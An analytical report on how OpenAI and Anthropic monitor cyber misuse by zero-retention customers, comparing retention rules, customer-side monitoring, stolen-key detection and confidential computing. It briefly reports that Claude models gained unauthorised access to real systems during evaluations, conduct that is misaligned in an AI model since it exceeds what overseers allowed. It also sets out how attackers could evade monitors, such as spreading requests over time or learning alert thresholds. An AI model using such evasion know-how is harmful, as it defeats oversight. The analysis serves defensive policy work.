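Verified customers can argue that they need less monitoring than others. The provider knows who they are and could sue them or report them to the police. Their prompts are unusually sensitive because they may describe unpatched flaws. Monitoring these customers would also produce many false alarms, because authorised attacks look like malicious ones.

*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that more powerful or permissive access should come with stronger vetting and more monitoring. As an invented example, if verification makes misuse 10 times less likely but a permissive model makes each case 20 times as harmful, the expected harm per user doubles. Verification outweighs the added harm only if it reduces the likelihood of misuse by a larger factor than the permissive model increases the damage.

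OpenAI's reply is especially strong when an account is stolen, because the company's good reputation doesn't constrain the intruder. Verified customers have a better case when they object to alerts for every exploit they write. A provider could instead look for signs that someone else is using the account, or that the work has moved to an unexpected target. Metadata is often enough for the first check, but the second needs some of the content or a signal that identifies the target.

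### Signs of a stolen key

From metadata, a provider can learn what is normal for each key and then look for changes:

- many more requests than usual, or much longer ones
- a new country or network, or two distant places at almost the same time
- a model or setting that the key has never used before, such as Daybreak Red
- activity at hours when the customer's staff are normally asleep
- a burst of blocked cyber requests from a key that has never triggered any

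This works better when the owner's use is regular. Suppose a key normally makes 1,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 100. An intruder who adds 1,000 requests in a day causes a jump of ten standard deviations, but one who adds 100 is hidden in the ordinary variation. If only one server uses the key, even a single request from another network would stand out, though an intruder who controls that server would pass this test too.

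Innocent changes also trigger alarms. If a provider watches 100,000 keys and one owner in 1,000 does something unusual each day, such as moving a service to a new data centre, it gets 100 false alarms a day. It therefore needs a first response that takes little effort. OpenAI's listed options include lowering quotas, requiring a fresh login and removing access. A fresh login works for a person, but a program that runs overnight with an API key can't do one, so the provider has to contact the key's owner and have the key replaced.

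OpenAI also compares suspected misuse with outside threat intelligence to find compromised accounts. When that intelligence consists of network addresses, the comparison works under ZDR too.

An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random point in its life can use it for three and a half days on average. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who used one company's key for about three weeks would have needed at least three such keys in a row. But a seven-day limit would not have prevented one affiliate's three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems.

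From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer allows static keys for Defense Access and recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, which lets a program prove its identity through the platform it runs on and receive short-lived credentials. This leaves no permanent key to store in a configuration file. The rule applies only to Defense Access members, so thieves can still look for long-lived keys at other companies, but those keys come with standard safeguards.

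Even under ZDR, metadata can show that someone is probably using a stolen key, and the provider can then cut that person off. But the provider can't tell from metadata what the intruder asked for or which organisation to warn.

### What traffic size and timing reveal

Researchers have tried to infer much more from metadata. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied what an eavesdropper could learn from encrypted traffic in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models, using 60 prompts in six categories, including code generation, summarising and adversarial requests. They gave their software only the size, direction and timing of packets, the small units in which data crosses a network.

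The software identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category of the prompt with 76.7% accuracy, partly because prompt length varied between categories. In a stricter test that used only response traffic and prompts the software had not seen before, accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. For teams of AI agents, the software identified which of ten tasks they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. When the agents were organised differently from those in the training data, accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%.

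The conditions were much easier than those in real traffic. The models were small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and every exchange belonged to one of the known categories. The software also had the start and end points of each exchange.

An even bigger problem would arise if misuse were rare. In the stricter test, the software recognised about 71% of adversarial requests, and about 66% of the requests it labelled adversarial really were. One in six requests in that test was adversarial, so these figures imply that the software mislabelled about 7% of non-adversarial requests. At the same error rates, if only one request in 1,000 were adversarial, about 99% of the software's "adversarial" labels would be wrong.

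A provider gains little from this method while it is processing a request, because a classifier can read the text directly. Timing would be useful only after the provider has deleted the prompt, or to someone who never had it, such as a customer's network team. Using timing would also require unusually detailed records. When Pouryousef and colleagues used only the volume of the response, which is close to what a provider needs for billing, they identified the category 37% of the time.

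An internet provider or anyone else on the network path can attempt the same inference, which creates a privacy risk. Simple defences don't remove it. Rewording prompts reduced the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%, which is still far better than guessing. An AI provider that stored packet timings to look for misuse would also keep a rough record of what its ZDR customers were working on. That record would contain too many false labels to be strong evidence against an attacker, but it could still reveal, for example, that a bank's security team had spent the weekend writing code.

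## Making retention a condition of using the most capable models

Anthropic decided in 2026 that it needed stored prompts, as well as real-time classifiers and metadata, to monitor its most capable models. From 9 June, customers could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 only if Anthropic or their cloud platform kept their prompts and responses for 30 days. This applied even to customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract.

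### How the rule changed between June and December

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic classes both as Covered Models, its term for models so much more capable than earlier ones that misuse would be more dangerous. By 24 November, Anthropic had added two newer pairs and listed all six models as covered.

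| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic designates Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Covered Models and requires 30 days of retention |
| 10 June | News outlets report that Microsoft has limited its employees' use of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models because of US export controls, and later restores them |
| 19 August | OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing (PSP), its automated monitoring for customers with ZDR |
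| 31 August | Anthropic designates Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and lets eligible customers use Fable models with ZDR in the meantime |
| 9 November | Anthropic designates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 23 November | Anthropic opens EFS to eligible customers as a public beta |
| 31 December | The interim ZDR offer ends on AWS |

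According to Anthropic, the rule changed nothing for customers who didn't already have ZDR.

Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the November version of EFS still requires customers to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but they can now keep them in their own cloud storage. In September, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, relaying a CNBC report, had described EFS as a replacement for the retention rule, which suggested that Anthropic was abandoning it.

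Retention also applies to more than the Covered Model. As of 24 November, ZDR was not available in any workspace or Azure subscription with access to a Covered Model. If a team adds Fable to a workspace where it already uses Opus, Anthropic will presumably start to keep the Opus prompts too. To avoid this, a company can create a separate workspace for Fable and leave ZDR on everywhere else.

At launch, Bedrock customers had to turn on data sharing with a programming command because AWS had no button for it. InfoQ (2026) warned that a company's existing security alerts for Bedrock would miss this change unless the company added a new source of events. It also described a policy that blocks every retention setting except "none" across a company, with exceptions for approved accounts. AWS recommended separate projects for Fable 5, which is sensible for protecting confidential data but also keeps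 a company's most sensitive work in the projects that leave no records.

### Who can read the retained data

The few approved reviewers who can open a flagged conversation cannot alter or suppress the log of their access. Anthropic's tools also stop reviewers from exporting or downloading the data, according to the *AI Advisory* from the security company JetStream Security.

These controls make it hard for one dishonest reviewer to copy a customer's prompts unnoticed. Eligible customers can see the access records themselves rather than relying on Anthropic's assurances. Those who manage their own encryption keys can usually disable the keys, but that would also prevent Anthropic's monitoring from reading the stored text.

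Anthropic said in July that it had set out its threat model for the retained data in a technical white paper on its Trust Center, a site for security documents. The paper also covers when Anthropic keeps data for longer than 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it, a safety investigation needs it, or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The two-year limit for flagged content applies here too, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. In its June announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days in "almost all cases".

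That may be true for customers overall but not for a security team. Fable's cyber classifiers block some harmless requests by design, and Anthropic doesn't say in its retention terms whether a block counts as a flag. If it does, Anthropic could keep a large part of a penetration tester's work for two years.

On Bedrock, Amazon rather than Anthropic keeps and reviews the records. Under some models' terms, Amazon can keep responses for safety review even if the customer tells Bedrock not to store them, so it may hold a response that the customer can no longer retrieve.

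This arrangement weakens one of Anthropic's main reasons for the rule, linking activity across accounts. Suppose an attacker uses Fable with one stolen key on Bedrock and another on Anthropic's own platform. Each company keeps 30 days of prompts from its own platform, but neither has the attacker's prompts from both.

### Why Anthropic wanted the records

Anthropic expected to lose business because of the rule. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, it predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", especially if competitors did not follow. But it considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Its willingness to lose business suggests that it believed this, but doesn't show that it was right.

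A provider can detect some of these attacks without storing text, by adding up classifier scores. Stored text is more useful after an alert, or after somebody discovers a new kind of attack.

When Anthropic learns of a new way to get past its safeguards, it can search the past 30 days for other people who used it.

In June, Anthropic also said it wanted retention in order to reduce false positives. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, Anthropic's staff can examine the request if it is retained and correct the mistake. Security teams have some of the strongest reasons to object to retention, but they might also benefit most from better classifiers.

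Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that an intruder with a stolen key sends requests that look ordinary individually. Stolen keys are the best argument for a retention rule without exceptions, because thieves can steal a key from any customer.

Anthropic also wants to detect agents that act destructively on their own. Checking customers' identities can't prevent this, since the customer has done nothing wrong. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Retained transcripts would show whether anything similar happens in customers' work.

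### What customers objected to

In the most prominent reaction, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. The company was worried about customer data and confidential information. It told staff to use Microsoft's own alternatives, though models from other partners remained available, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

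According to Windows Central, the concern was that investigators at Anthropic, a rival company, might read a Microsoft employee's prompt if Anthropic's systems flagged it. Microsoft was also cautious about using a Claude model that it offered to its own customers through Foundry. All these reports are based on The Verge's unnamed sources.

For many regulated companies, the main obstacle was administrative. Help Net Security explains that a company that lets Anthropic store its data has to treat Anthropic as another trusted data vendor, tell its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its internal rules on sensitive material. The GDPR does not rule out 30 days of retention, so CX Today overstated the problem when it claimed that storing the data violated the regulation.

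Forrester, a research firm, objected that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, and that customers couldn't opt out. It also warned that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. If the company that makes a hospital's scheduling software adopted Fable, the hospital's data might end up in a 30-day log even though the hospital had never adopted the model itself. Forrester advised customers to demand that such suppliers include terms on logging in their contracts.

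Some customers publicly supported the retention rule. The June version of Anthropic's help page carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. But Stripe preferred to hold the records itself, and in September it welcomed EFS because EFS would let it use Covered Models while keeping the logs in its own AWS environment.

The two sides largely agree that stored prompts are useful. Anthropic reported that most of the companies it consulted understood the security argument, and they included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security notes, however, that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. They objected to who would hold the data and who would read it.

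A central log also adds risks, since thieves can steal it and courts can order the company to hand it over. These risks grow as models become more capable. CX Today points out that an agent working across a company's systems may expose far more information than a chatbot conversation. Fable can work on a coding project for days, so 30 days of its traffic could include most of a company's code and many of the passwords that protect it.

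The commercial cost of requiring retention is hard to measure. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic discussed Fable's retention problem in its October share prospectus. He mentions the problem as one explanation for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, along with several unpopular Opus models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. All of these came within a few months of each other, so nobody can tell how many customers the retention rule drove away.

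The effect on security depends on which model those customers used instead. If a bank stayed with an older Claude model under ZDR, Anthropic still had no prompts to search, but the danger was lower because an intruder with the bank's key had a weaker model to work with. If the bank moved to an equally capable model from another provider under ZDR, the danger stayed about the same and Anthropic lost the business.

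The second outcome was possible because, as Metz notes, OpenAI continued to offer eligible customers ZDR for its most advanced models. But OpenAI requires PSP for GPT-6 Cyber, so a bank that left Anthropic to avoid all monitoring of stored records would still have faced such monitoring if it used that model.

### OpenAI's rule for individual customers

Under its Safety Retention clause, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM) from individual customers to deal with severe risks, which presumably include serious cyberattacks. The comparison below uses the terms as of late November 2026.

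| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Everyone who uses a Covered Model, unless exempt | Specific customers, for specific models |
| Reason required | None beyond using the model | Investigating or preventing severe risk |
| Notice | Public list of Covered Models | Written notice to the customer in advance |
| What the provider keeps | All prompts and responses | Content that classifiers flag |
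| How long | At least 30 days | No separate period given |
| Human review | Possible for flagged content | Possible for flagged content |

OpenAI's targeted approach intrudes much less on innocent customers. Suppose 1,000 companies with ZDR use a powerful model, and thieves steal keys from five of them in a year. Under a general rule, the provider would also store prompts from the other 995, while under a targeted one it could, in principle, store prompts from only the five.

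But OpenAI must first identify those five without the prompts from the start of the attack. The advance notice makes the problem worse. If the customer is the attacker, the letter gives them time to move elsewhere. If a thief is using the customer's key, the customer will probably replace it at once, which stops the attack but leaves OpenAI with almost nothing to retain.

Safety Retention is more useful when suspicious activity is likely to continue after the notice. For example, a coding product may have thousands of users, several of whom keep asking for help with malware. OpenAI could keep the flagged prompts while the company behind the product looks for the people responsible. But OpenAI would keep only what the classifiers flag, so an espionage campaign made up of routine tasks could continue without any of its text being retained.

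In keeping flagged content, OpenAI's measure for customers under serious suspicion resembles what Anthropic's ordinary ZDR customers accept from the start.

Another clause in OpenAI's terms could reach more customers. It lets OpenAI, after written notice, move a customer from ZDR to Private Retention with PSP, which keeps encrypted logs, and it does not mention severe risk. The terms don't limit how many customers OpenAI can move, so it could make retention close to a general rule by sending notices to individual customers.

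### What the interim exemption leaves open

As of 24 November, the exemption from Anthropic's retention rule covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not the Mythos models. It applied only to customers' own internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can apply. Anthropic describes the exemption as temporary and can withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse.

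The exemption therefore still applied the day after the EFS beta opened. Anthropic could also still authorise ZDR for Covered Models under its documentation of 4 December. AWS offers the exemption on Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS until 31 December 2026, while Anthropic's own terms give no end date. EFS was not yet available on Microsoft Foundry in November, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, so customers there may need the exemption for longer.

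Anthropic can still block exempt requests, suspend accounts and, if its ordinary ZDR terms apply, keep flagged sessions. It has no stored record of anything else. The same gap existed before June, but the model is now more capable.

Limiting the exemption to internal applications reduces the danger somewhat, because a company can't use it to offer Fable to outsiders unless it has a separate agreement with Anthropic for its product. But the limit doesn't stop a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen key. Anthropic would also struggle to enforce it, because metadata alone rarely shows whether a request came from an internal tool or a product for outsiders.

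Anthropic introduced retention partly because thieves had misused enterprise customers' credentials. The retention rule affected only customers with ZDR, many of them large enterprises, and the exemption removes the stored records for those who are eligible. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the exemption leaves some of the accounts the company was most worried about without the protection it had called essential.

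This decision has reasonable defences. Fable's safeguards block exploit development and other high-risk work for ordinary users, and large banks have their own security teams. Some of these banks may also log their own requests, although the published terms of the exemption don't require it. Anthropic may have judged that a few months of extra risk were better than losing these customers before EFS was ready.

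Still, on AWS those months total four times the retention window. If a thief uses an exempt bank's key in October and the bank finds out in January, the October prompts can't be recovered when the exemption ends. Neither Anthropic nor AWS states in its terms how many customers are exempt, so outsiders can't estimate how much traffic this affects.

### Whether 30 days suits slow campaigns

Anthropic argues that it must store data for a "meaningful period of time", but as Help Net Security points out, it has not argued that the period must be 30 days. According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in August that unusual activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", and by that standard 30 days is more than enough.

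Thirty days is also long enough to cover some of the known campaigns. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's key for about three weeks, so a 30-day log could have held all of that activity if Anthropic had noticed it soon after it began or ended. But a 30-day log would hold only about a ninth of the nine-month campaign against Vietnamese organisations, and probably not the part in which the group first broke in.

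Attackers can also make automatic detection harder by spreading their requests over time. In the earlier example, a provider that added up the scores of 30 malicious requests caught 66% of attackers. Suppose an attacker spreads those requests evenly over 90 days, and the provider analyses each 30-day period separately, then deletes the data. Each analysis then covers only ten requests, and the detection rate falls to about 34%, the same as if the attacker had split the requests among three accounts that the provider couldn't link.

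The provider can avoid this loss without keeping prompts longer. If it keeps each account's scores for 90 days, it can add up all 30 and catch 66% again. By then it would have deleted the text from the first 60 days, so an investigator would know the account had looked suspicious for three months but could read only the last month's prompts.

How much data the software analyses together matters as much as how much it stores. Anthropic says EFS examines a "rolling window" of traffic, but Help Net Security notes that the company has not disclosed the window's length. If it were three days, the software would never analyse two steps together from an attacker who waited a week between them, even though all the prompts from the past 30 days were still stored.

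Keeping the text longer would help investigators, but it would also make a breach worse. In the earlier example of a coding product with 50,000 developers, a 30-day log contained 6,900 sessions with a credential. A 90-day log would contain 20,700 and still cover only a third of a nine-month campaign.

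## Automated monitoring of records the customer holds

Many of the companies that objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule accepted that stored prompts help catch attackers, but they didn't want Anthropic to hold or read theirs. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) are attempts to meet that objection. In both systems, the customer can keep its prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls while the provider's software searches them for signs of misuse. The customer's staff then investigate what the software finds. The provider can look for patterns across many requests without its employees reading any of them, but it depends on the customer to keep the records and act on the alerts.

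### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August 2026. For a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), it works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the real-time classifiers judge it as before.
2. The prompt and response go into encrypted storage on infrastructure that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's software examines related interactions together. It looks for patterns such as someone repeatedly probing the safeguards or disguising an attack as routine research.
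4. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the content, even after a flag.
6. The customer can investigate using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to share some of them with OpenAI.

A developer at a bank might ask about a weakness in a supplier's software on Monday and about hiding remote access on Thursday. If the monitoring software links the two conversations, the bank's security team can read both and ask the developer what they were for. OpenAI might see only that the bank's account triggered a severe cyber alert on Thursday. It could suspend the account, but it wouldn't know which supplier to warn.

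OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation of 23 November refers customers to this paper and to a setup guide, but searches of the public web found neither. In the documentation, OpenAI says only that customers must set up storage they control and meet "additional technical and operational requirements". It omits several details an outsider would need to judge the system, including how long customers must keep the records, whether they can delete them early, and how the software identifies related interactions.

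PSP was also slow to reach customers. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that gave no date for a wider launch. OpenAI claimed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it monitored its frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, but it did not list the exceptions.

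### Private Retention, formerly Eyes Off

OpenAI also uses PSP in an arrangement called Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off. Under this arrangement, OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages, so the customer no longer has ZDR. OpenAI can impose the arrangement on a customer by written notice.

It is unclear who holds the encryption keys to these logs. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option in which it would store the content but the customer would control the keys, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them. In its November documentation, OpenAI says only that the logs are encrypted and that no human will review them unless the law requires it. If only the customer had the keys, OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry out a legally required review. OpenAI separately lets customers encrypt data with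 keys they manage at AWS, Google or Microsoft, but it describes this as covering application state and doesn't mention abuse-monitoring logs.

Private Retention may also store only some of a customer's requests. OpenAI states that it may retain "flagged content and a sample of requests" from its Decisions API for automated review, and that the same policy applies to the Responses API. It doesn't give the sample size. If the sample were one request in ten, chosen at random, an attack made up of 1,000 unflagged requests would leave about 100 in the log, which might be enough for software to recognise the attack. But if the only evidence were two unflagged questions asked days apart, the chance that the log contained both would be 1%.

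Customers may find alerts harder to investigate under Private Retention than with ZDR and PSP, because the records are in OpenAI's storage instead of their own. OpenAI expects customers to investigate using information in their own systems, but a former ZDR customer may have kept no log of its own.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026. It has three parts, and the customer can turn on each one separately:

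- storage in the customer's own account at AWS, Google or Microsoft
- encryption keys that the customer manages
- fully automated review, so that no Anthropic employee needs to look at the data

Knowing that a company uses EFS is therefore not enough to tell who can read its prompts. If the company turned on only the storage, its logs would be in its own cloud account, but Anthropic's reviewers could presumably still open flagged conversations.

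With all three parts on, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic, dropping the oldest records from the analysis as new ones arrive. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. An endorsement on Anthropic's page, evidently from Wells Fargo, reads, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

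Records that the customer holds may still leave the customer's account. Anthropic warns EFS customers that their cloud providers will bill them for storage, reads, writes and "data egress", the transfer of data out of a cloud service. The egress charge suggests that the monitoring software runs elsewhere and copies at least some of the records there for analysis.

Reports differ on how much control customers have over deletion. In September, The Stack reported in *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies". Metz reported in November that they had to keep it for 30 days. Both could be right if customers set their own policies but must keep the data for at least 30 days.

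Anthropic has not said whether it receives any signal when its software flags a customer. It runs the software, so it could easily count the flags. It also still has the results of its real-time classifiers, since EFS does not change how the models behave. As of 24 November, Anthropic stated that its usage policy and enforcement systems continued to apply to customers who had temporary ZDR for its Fable models. It did not say the same about EFS, though it would be odd if customers moving to EFS faced weaker enforcement.

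EFS had been in public beta for only a day at that point, and Anthropic's help page still described a phased rollout starting in the autumn. Customers had to apply through a form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which stated that applying did not guarantee access.

### How software can read records that staff can't

The monitoring software, which the provider writes, has to decrypt the records before it can analyse them. A customer can hold the key and let only that software use it, but an engineer at the provider could change the software to copy the decrypted text elsewhere. The customer therefore has to trust the provider's rules about who may change the software, or have a technical way to check what is running.

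Confidential computing offers part of that check by processing data in an isolated area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, explains that sensitive data on such a chip is always either encrypted or inside a protected region. According to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, the aim is to keep the data from the provider, even one with full administrative control of the server.

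Isolation is of little use if the wrong program is running inside the protected area. Remote attestation deals with this by proving to someone elsewhere which code the chip has loaded. In outline, it works like this:

1. The customer sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip computes a hash of the loaded code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the code changes.
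3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it approved.
5. If they match, the customer releases the decryption key through a connection that ends inside the protected area.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists both memory isolation and attestation among the guarantees for running a model on confidential data.

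A matching hash proves that the code is the approved version, but not that the approved version is harmless. Someone still has to read the code to check that it sends out only the alert. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Limiting what an alert can contain reduces the damage if the reviewer misses something. If each alert contains only one of ten categories and one of four severity levels, it has 40 possible values, far too few to reveal a prompt to OpenAI.

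Neither company's public description of its monitoring system mentions confidential computing or attestation. OpenAI does use both in Private Inference, a separate product it sells alongside PSP. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Private Inference processes prompts in "attested confidential environments" and that OpenAI began testing it with a small group of customers on 25 November. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from a Chinese news site, describes Private Inference and ZDR with PSP as the two components of a package called Private Intelligence. Private Inference protects data while the model is running, whereas PSP analyses records of earlier requests, so hardware protection for Private Inference does not imply hardware protection for PSP.

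OpenAI may be planning to use trusted execution environments for both inference and storage. Its job advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team that builds these environments and features for "private inference and storage". Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs predates EFS and is about running a model rather than searching logs.

Private Inference could also create a gap in monitoring. If OpenAI can't read a prompt while the model is processing it, the real-time classifier can check the prompt only if it also runs inside the protected hardware. OpenAI had not disclosed how the product worked when the Chinese site IT之家 covered the test on 26 November in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

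### Design problems OpenAI has named

Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data. The talk's abstract names five problems with such designs: trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates. It doesn't mention PSP or elaborate on the problems, but they would affect a system that monitors for cyber misuse.

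Updates are a problem because every new version of a classifier has a new hash. If a provider improved its classifier every week and a bank took four weeks to approve each version, the bank would always be running a version at least four weeks old, and an attacker with a newer technique could exploit the delay. The bank could approve updates automatically, but then it would be trusting the provider's engineers again.

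Failures in the monitoring software are hard to investigate because OpenAI's engineers can't open the customer's records. Engineers normally investigate a failure by looking at the data that caused it. If the software misses an attack or crashes on an unusual file, they would have to ask the customer for the records or reproduce the failure with invented data.

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that a customer has to trust from the parts it doesn't. The software that reads the records might run inside protected hardware while the software that writes the alerts runs outside it. If the alerts quote the prompts, that text leaves the protected hardware. Running all monitoring inside protected hardware might also be expensive or slow, because capacity is likely to be limited. The head of the Private Inference project said in November that OpenAI was still acquiring confidential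 computing capacity to expand the test.

### The systems compared

The table uses the companies' announcements and their terms of late November 2026. "Not stated" means that these leave the point open.

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | EFS with all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of records | Customer | OpenAI | Customer |
| Encryption keys | Customer | Customer in the August preview, not stated in November | Customer |
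| Who reviews a flag | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, with their own records | Customer's staff |
| Signal to the provider | Category and severity | Category and severity | Not stated |
| Power to suspend | OpenAI, using the signal | OpenAI, using the signal | Not stated for flags under EFS |
| Appeal | Customer may share records with OpenAI | Customer may share records with OpenAI | Not stated |

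How well these arrangements work depends mainly on who the attacker is.

### An outsider with a stolen key

Customer-side review works best when an outsider has stolen a company's API key, because the company is also a victim and wants the attack to stop. Its security team knows which employees use the key and what they are working on. The team can also read the attacker's commands to identify and warn the other organisations under attack.

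The stored records should also be more complete than the company's own logs, which can miss requests that an intruder sends directly to the provider. In PSP and EFS, the records seem to come from the provider's side, so they should include those requests.

The main weakness is slow response. If a flag arrives at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m., an attack as fast as the three-hour ShinyHunters takeover will already be over. OpenAI could suspend the key in the meantime because it receives the alert's severity. If Anthropic receives no signal under EFS, the attack continues until the customer's staff read the flag, unless a real-time classifier or another check stops it.

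An intruder who breaks into the company's cloud account might also get the code and passwords in the stored records, or delete the records to destroy evidence. A company can reduce both risks by keeping the records in a separate cloud account with different administrators. The big cloud providers also offer storage in which nobody can change or delete a file before a set date. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement mentions requiring either measure.

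### A dishonest employee

When the attacker is an employee, the company can connect the account to a person and ask their manager whether they had permission. OpenAI can't do either if it has only a category and a severity rating. Anthropic notes that large companies have long monitored their staff for insider risk, so many already have people who do this work.

An employee who misuses the model may also be the person who reviews the flags. In a small company, one engineer might manage the cloud account, hold the encryption keys and receive the alerts. That engineer could dismiss a flag as an authorised test, then delete the records behind it. Sending every flag to two people in different departments would make this harder, as would a log of deletions that the engineer can't edit.

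Under PSP, a dishonest engineer can't suppress the signal that goes to OpenAI. If an account produces a series of severe alerts and its owner never responds, that is suspicious in itself, and OpenAI can contact someone senior at the company. Anthropic's description of EFS doesn't mention a similar safeguard.

A company may prefer to keep misuse quiet even if its security team is honest. If the team discovers that an employee used Claude to steal a competitor's data, telling the competitor could expose the company to a lawsuit. The company could instead fire the employee and say nothing, and nobody else would know whom to warn because only the company can read the records. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the customer's people as taking it "from there", but doesn't mention a duty to answer a flag or to inform a victim.

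### A customer that is the attacker

Customer-side review is useless when the customer is the attacker. A consultancy that secretly sells break-ins would receive the alerts about its own attacks and could use them to improve its methods. If an alert arrived after five related requests but not after four, the consultancy could learn to stop at four. Attackers already get some of this information when a real-time classifier blocks a request, but from a full alert they would also learn which combinations of requests look suspicious.

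OpenAI is better protected than Anthropic appears to be, because it receives alerts and can suspend the account without the customer's cooperation. But if the consultancy claims that the alerts came from authorised tests, OpenAI can check this only against the records the consultancy chooses to share.

The consultancy could also delete its records or withdraw the key that lets the software read them. Deletion would prevent the software from connecting next week's requests with this week's and remove evidence that an investigator would need later, but it wouldn't undo any alert the provider had already received.

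A provider could at least detect deleted or changed records by keeping a 32-byte hash of each record it writes to the customer's storage. For a customer who makes a million requests a day, 30 days of hashes would take less than a gigabyte. The monitoring software could regularly recompute the hashes from the stored records, and the provider could suspend customers whose records had disappeared or changed. This wouldn't recover the lost text. Neither company's announcement describes such a check, though it could be among PSP's unpublished technical requirements.

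Few attackers will be able to pass as a large bank, and both companies decide who is eligible for these systems. The risk is probably higher with coding products and other intermediaries. Anthropic is working to extend EFS to products built on Claude. In an endorsement on Anthropic's page, Cognition, which makes coding agents, promises that "customer data and identities never leave our side". Cognition's own security team could catch a user attacking a hospital if it reviewed the flags, but if each business customer reviewed its own flags, a criminal among them would again be reviewing their own attack.

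### Linking attacks across customers

OpenAI and Anthropic justify longer monitoring partly by citing attackers who coordinate across accounts. Their systems can plausibly link several accounts within one company, because the records are stored together. It is much less clear whether they can link accounts at different companies.

Suppose an attacker uses API keys stolen from three companies to attack one hospital. Each company's records contain a third of the attack. To recognise the hospital's name in all three sets, the software would have to combine records that the customers encrypted with different keys, or extract something comparable from each set. A keyed token for the target's name would be enough, but OpenAI promises to receive only a category and a severity.

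Those two facts aren't enough to find the connection. If OpenAI receives 2,000 severe cyber alerts in a week, there are about two million possible pairs of alerts, and only three of them link two parts of the attack on the hospital. Metadata could narrow the search, for instance if the same network address appears in all three accounts, but an attacker who uses a different address for each key would avoid this.

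Anthropic says EFS allows monitoring "across time and accounts", but doesn't specify whether the accounts can belong to different customers. If they can't, EFS loses some of what Anthropic wanted from 30-day retention, including the ability to search all customers' traffic for a newly discovered attack. It could recover part of this ability by running an updated detector over each customer's stored records, which would be an advantage over keeping only classifier scores. But under fully automated review, the results would go to the customers, including any responsible for the attack.

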